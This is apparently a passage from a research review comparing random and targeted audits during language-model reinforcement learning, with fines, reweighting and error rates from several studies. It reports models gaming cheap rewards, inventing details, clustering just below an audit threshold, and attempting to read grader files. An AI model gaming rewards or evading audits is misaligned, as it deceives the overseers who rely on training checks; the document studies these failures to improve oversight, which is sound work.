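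### Auditing one answer in ten

The "fewest passes" rule stops working when the audit rate is too low. In LeetCode, late error rates in two seeds were 0.1% and 0.3% with a 20% audit rate, but 40% and 45% with a 10% rate. At 10%, too few groups were audited to outweigh the reward for errors in the other groups.

With weighting, a 10% audit rate was sufficient. In one seed, the group-level correction left a late error rate of 0.8% with 540 audits. Multiplying the changes under the "fewest passes" rule by 3.1 left an error rate of 0.04% with 456 audits. Li and colleagues chose that multiplier from a fully checked set of answers, so using it doesn't make the rule unbiased.

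Simply raising the penalty was less reliable. Lowering the reward for a caught error from −2.5 to −11.5 reduced accepted errors to about 2% halfway through the run, but they were back at 10% by the end. When training continued from there, the rate reached 45% within ten steps, so a study that stopped after 20 steps would have reported a success.

A developer can get some warning before training starts that errors will persist. Li and colleagues calculated the push on the errors for about 1,000 prompts at the starting model, and its sign correctly predicted whether errors would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs. They had registered 16 of those predictions beforehand, and 13 were right. But a stronger push didn't guarantee a better result. In a run that started from a later checkpoint, an adaptive rule had a more negative push than the "fewest passes" rule but finished with a late error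 rate of 48%, compared with 31% for "fewest passes".

### Rare large fines and frequent small ones

Wang and colleagues studied a failure that occurs by degrees. They used a reward model's score as the proxy reward and the average score of two larger reward models as the trusted reward. By the end of training without audits, 41% of the gain on the proxy reward had no matching gain on the trusted one. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, the resulting models invented details 97% of the time, up from 83% before reinforcement learning.

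Let z_p be the cheap reward, z_g the trusted reward, and ρ = z_p − z_g the unearned part. An unaudited answer receives z_p. An audited one receives

z_g − F × max(0, ρ − τ)

so the audit replaces the cheap reward and also fines any unearned reward above a tolerance τ. They raised the fine F as the audit probability p fell, keeping p × F at 1.

Two language models judged quality by comparing each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers before reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows the improvement over no audits divided by the number of audits.

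| Audit probability | Fine F | Win rate | Audits per run | Points gained per 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 66.6% | 0 | |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 6,100 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 15,400 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 61,400 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 15,400 | 0.09 |
| Targeted, 8.2% in practice | 20 | 73.1% | 25,200 | 0.26 |
| 100% | | 75.7% | 307,200 | 0.03 |

Raising the audit probability from 2% to 20% improved the win rate by about 4 points (95% interval: 1.6 to 6.5). Most of that gain came between 2% and 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a point.

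Noise is again a likely reason. With 2% audits, the most heavily fined answer had an advantage of −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20%, so a few fined answers could dominate an update. But frequent audits also bring more of the trusted reward into training, even when the expected fine stays the same. To check this, Wang and colleagues removed the fine at 5% audits and still found an improvement of 1.4 points over no audits. They didn't run the same comparison at 20%, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit at that rate comes from the fine.

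This design does not estimate the reward that a full audit would give. An answer's average reward is

(1 − p) × z_p + p × [z_g − F × max(0, ρ − τ)]

which simplifies to

z_p − p × ρ − p × F × max(0, ρ − τ)

Replacing the reward z_p with the trusted reward on every answer would give z_p − ρ, where ρ is the unearned reward. Partial audits with a fine subtract a different amount on average. Suppose the audit probability p is 5%, and audited answers pay a fine F of 20 when ρ exceeds a tolerance of 1. An answer with 0.8 of unearned reward loses only 0.04 on average, so the model can keep nearly all of it. An answer with 2 loses 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 on average. Auditing every answer with the same fine would take 2 + 20 = 22 from the second answer, where full replacement would take 2. A reweighted design would match full replacement on average by giving audited answers z_p − ρ/p and leaving the rest at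 z_p.

The fine still partly substitutes for a weight, because it grows in proportion to 1/p. This may be why random audits at only 5% helped here, while audits at 33% with a fixed penalty failed in LeetCode. The tasks and training methods also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Random or targeted audits

Wang and colleagues' targeted design audited an answer whenever the main reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. It gained 0.26 points per thousand audits. Random audits gained about as much at a 5% audit rate (0.28), but only 0.10 at 2% and 0.08 at 20%.

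The targeted runs had an overall win rate of 73.1%, compared with 70.9% for random audits at 5%, but they also used about 64% more audits. The difference in win rate could be due to chance, since the interval ranged from 1 point worse to 5.3 points better for the targeted runs.

The number of random audits was predictable. The targeted rule was meant to audit 5% of answers, but its rate rose to 8.2% because the two reward models disagreed more often as training changed the model. A model may also learn to stay below a fixed audit threshold. Under the targeted rule, Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

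The large advantage of targeting in LeetCode comes from a different comparison, in which random audits used a penalty too weak for their audit rate. The "fewest passes" rule concentrated the same penalty where it had the most effect. After Li and colleagues reweighted random audits, errors fell under both approaches. The two approaches still differed in accuracy, but choosing better probabilities for the random audits removed most of that difference.

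Better targeting could in principle save many more labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies how to choose which training examples receive true labels when the rest get labels inferred from the model's own answers. Its criterion favours groups where the true labels would change the advantages most. Li and colleagues applied this criterion with the true labels known in advance, and it matched the "fewest passes" rule in Countdown-Code with 648 audits instead of 1,403. Developers can't choose audits this way because they don't have the labels beforehand, but the result suggests how many audits a good predictor might save.

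Training only on the audited groups, which avoids the cheap check's mistakes, nearly eliminated accepted errors and maintained accuracy in training. But answers unexpectedly grew longer, and 34% of those on new puzzles never reached a conclusion. A developer who tracked only errors and accuracy during training would have missed this.

### Small models and cheap audits

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The coding runs lasted only 40 steps, too few to show whether errors would return later, which is a concern because they returned quickly under the heavier penalty. Several of the most informative comparisons used a single seed, including the one with improved audit allocation.

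Errors were already common at the start of Li and colleagues' experiments. A batch of 256 answers contained about 64 accepted errors, so a 10% audit rate would catch about six. If only 1% of answers were accepted errors, a batch would contain two or three, and random 10% audits would miss all of them about three quarters of the time. Most updates would then include no correction, and a few would include a very large one. The experiments didn't test these conditions, which a developer would face when trying to stop errors before they spread.

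The audits described as expensive were cheap to run, since they compared digits, ran tests or called a reward model. If each audit cost $50, the 72 in the digit puzzle would cost $3,600, and the roughly 1,400 in a short Countdown-Code run would cost about $70,000. Auditing 5% of answers in Wang and colleagues' longer runs would cost about $770,000. At those prices, a developer would have more reason to choose audits carefully, but less money for the trial runs that show which way of choosing them works.

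All three studies also treated the audit as the truth during training. Li and colleagues warn that if an audit has blind spots, training would push the model towards them. This risk is greatest for Wang and colleagues' design, because its trusted reward also comes from reward models. On 444 test comparisons, two independent language-model judges agreed with that reward about 85% of the time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies this problem by training 4B models on flawed checks, including a language-model judge, and uses an exact check for comparison.

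*ABC-Align* (2026) tests a 3B-parameter model on school mathematics, with trusted labels for 5%, 10% or 30% of prompts and a reward model's scores for the rest. It compares a method that adapts to the quality of those scores with two baselines, training on the trusted labels alone and simply pooling the labels and scores. Its design reveals the correctness of every answer to a labelled prompt, unlike audits that check individual accepted answers.

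*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits in a much larger training effort with 147 environments. Every one to three days, its developers searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also reconstructed the work from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment to see what the model did. Checking high-scoring sessions is a sensible way to find faults in a grader, since a model that has learned to exploit a fault should score well. But the top three sessions aren't a random sample, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate in the rest.
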